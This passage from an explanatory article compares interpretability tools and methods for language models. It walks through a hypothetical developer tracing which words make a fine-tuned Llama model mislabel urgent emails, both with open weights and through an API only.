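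KnowThyself can also write the input sentence itself. In the paper's example, a user asks how the model attends to other tokens for the word "she" but doesn't supply a sentence, so the assistant writes "Maria went to the library because she needed a book." Maria is the only person in this sentence, so if "she" attends strongly to "Maria", the user can't tell whether the model is using gender or just attending to the nearest person. "Maria told John that she needed a book" would be a better test, because John is nearer to "she". The assistant is meant for beginners, who are unlikely to notice that the choice of sentence matters.

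In the same example, the user asks whether her model shows gender bias in how it answers questions. The assistant samples prompts from BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias in open-ended text, and scores what the model writes. The scores may be informative, but they measure bias in open-ended writing rather than in answers to questions.

Mechanist, the agent system from Wang and colleagues that outscored Claude Code at retesting published claims, has a much larger library of 32 methods in 11 families. Each method comes with code and instructions that cover its inputs, parameters, outputs, evaluation, common failures and what to try next. Once a conclusion is supported, another agent checks whether it still holds with a different method, dataset or model.

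When the interface states what each method outputs, the agent can combine methods. Testing Llama2-7B's 352,256 MLP neurons by ablation takes one run per neuron for each prompt. A gradient method can rank all of them in a few passes, and the agent can then ablate only the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of screening and warn that gradients can miss effects that later computation cancels or amplifies. The agent won't ablate the neurons that the screening misses, so their effects are never measured exactly.

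This only works if the descriptions are accurate. Wang and colleagues put the tuned lens in a family of methods that they say need no additional training or labelled data. The tuned lens needs no labels, but it does need training. An agent that relied on the family's description would underestimate the work needed for any model without a published lens. It would be safer to state the requirements for each method separately.

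### One developer's question

Suppose a company uses a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B to label customer emails "urgent" or "not urgent". The model labels some urgent emails "not urgent", and a developer wants to know which words are responsible. She has the model's weights, one GPU for an afternoon, and 300 labelled emails, including 40 that the model wrongly labels "not urgent". She doesn't have the training data, because the contractor who trained the model kept it. All the figures except the model's size are invented.

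She can rule out methods by access, then by data, cost and the type of answer she needs:

| Method | Ruled out by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data attribution | Access | She doesn't have the training data |
| Probe | Data | 300 emails are too few for activations with 4,096 entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | Data | Public ones were trained on the original model, and 300 emails can't train a new one |
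| Distributed alignment search | Data | She has no causal model to test |
| Exact patching of every edge | Cost | About 70 days |
| Patching of heads | Answer | It returns heads |
| Logit lens | Answer | It returns words the model might write, not words in the email |
| Attention maps | Answer | They don't show whether a word raised or lowered a label's score |
| Integrated gradients | – | Remains |
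| Replacing words in the email | – | Remains |

The model has 32 layers of 32 heads. If we count connections between heads the same way as for GPT-2 small, it has about 1.5 million. Testing each connection on 40 emails, at ten runs per second, would take 70 days. Patching the 1,024 heads instead would take just over an hour, so running time doesn't rule that out.

The two remaining methods work well together. The developer runs integrated gradients on the 40 errors, perhaps with Interpreto or Inseq, and finds that polite phrases such as "no rush" score highly in 25 of them. She then replaces these phrases with neutral ones, and the label changes to "urgent" in 15 of the 25. As a control, she replaces other phrases of the same length in the same emails, and three labels change. So the polite phrases seem to matter in about 12 of the 40 errors, and something else must explain most of the rest.

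Integrated gradients suggested which words to replace, so she could have skipped it if she had suspected polite phrases from the start. Replacing words doesn't require access to activations, so this part of the answer comes from an ordinary experiment on the model's behaviour.

Different methods would be suitable if she wanted to suppress the reaction to politeness inside the model. A list of words wouldn't show her where to intervene, but patching attention heads might. For that she would need pairs of emails that line up token by token, which she could write by replacing "no rush" with a phrase that has the same number of tokens.

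None of the tools above applies all four filters for her. Know-MRI's matching rule covers the data, and KnowThyself's router tries to infer the type of answer from the question's wording. Mechanist's instructions cover the most, including inputs, outputs, costs and limits, but Mechanist is built for research projects rather than quick checks.

### With only an API

Many companies use models that they can reach only through an API, a service that accepts a prompt and returns text. They can't use methods that need weights, gradients or activations, but they can still replace words in the prompt, ask the model to explain itself, or sample many answers. If the API lets them supply the beginning of a reply, they can also cut a reasoning trace at a chosen sentence and resample the rest.

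She can also estimate Shapley values with KernelSHAP, a method in Wang and colleagues' library that samples subsets of the input and works with any model. An email of 12 sentences has 4,096 subsets of sentences, few enough to test them all, but an email of 150 words has about 10⁴⁵ subsets of words. Sampling 500 subsets per email would take 20,000 calls for the 40 errors. Wang and colleagues advise reporting the approximation error along with the scores.

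The number of calls she needs depends heavily on whether the API returns probabilities. If it does, one call shows that removing "no rush" raises the probability of "urgent" from 50% to 55%. If it returns only text, she has to estimate both probabilities from repeated answers. She would need about 1,600 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though large effects take far fewer. The provider may also update the model between calls, so she should run both versions of an email at about the same time.

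nnsight can convert an experiment into a graph of operations and send it to NDIF, a service that runs it on a hosted model. This lets researchers without a large GPU read and overwrite activations remotely, but only in models with open weights.

If the model is closed, the developer could get hypotheses from an open model that makes similar mistakes. If integrated gradients on the open model points to "no rush", she can test that phrase on the closed model through its API. The result applies to the closed model, but any heads or neurons she finds in the open model do not.
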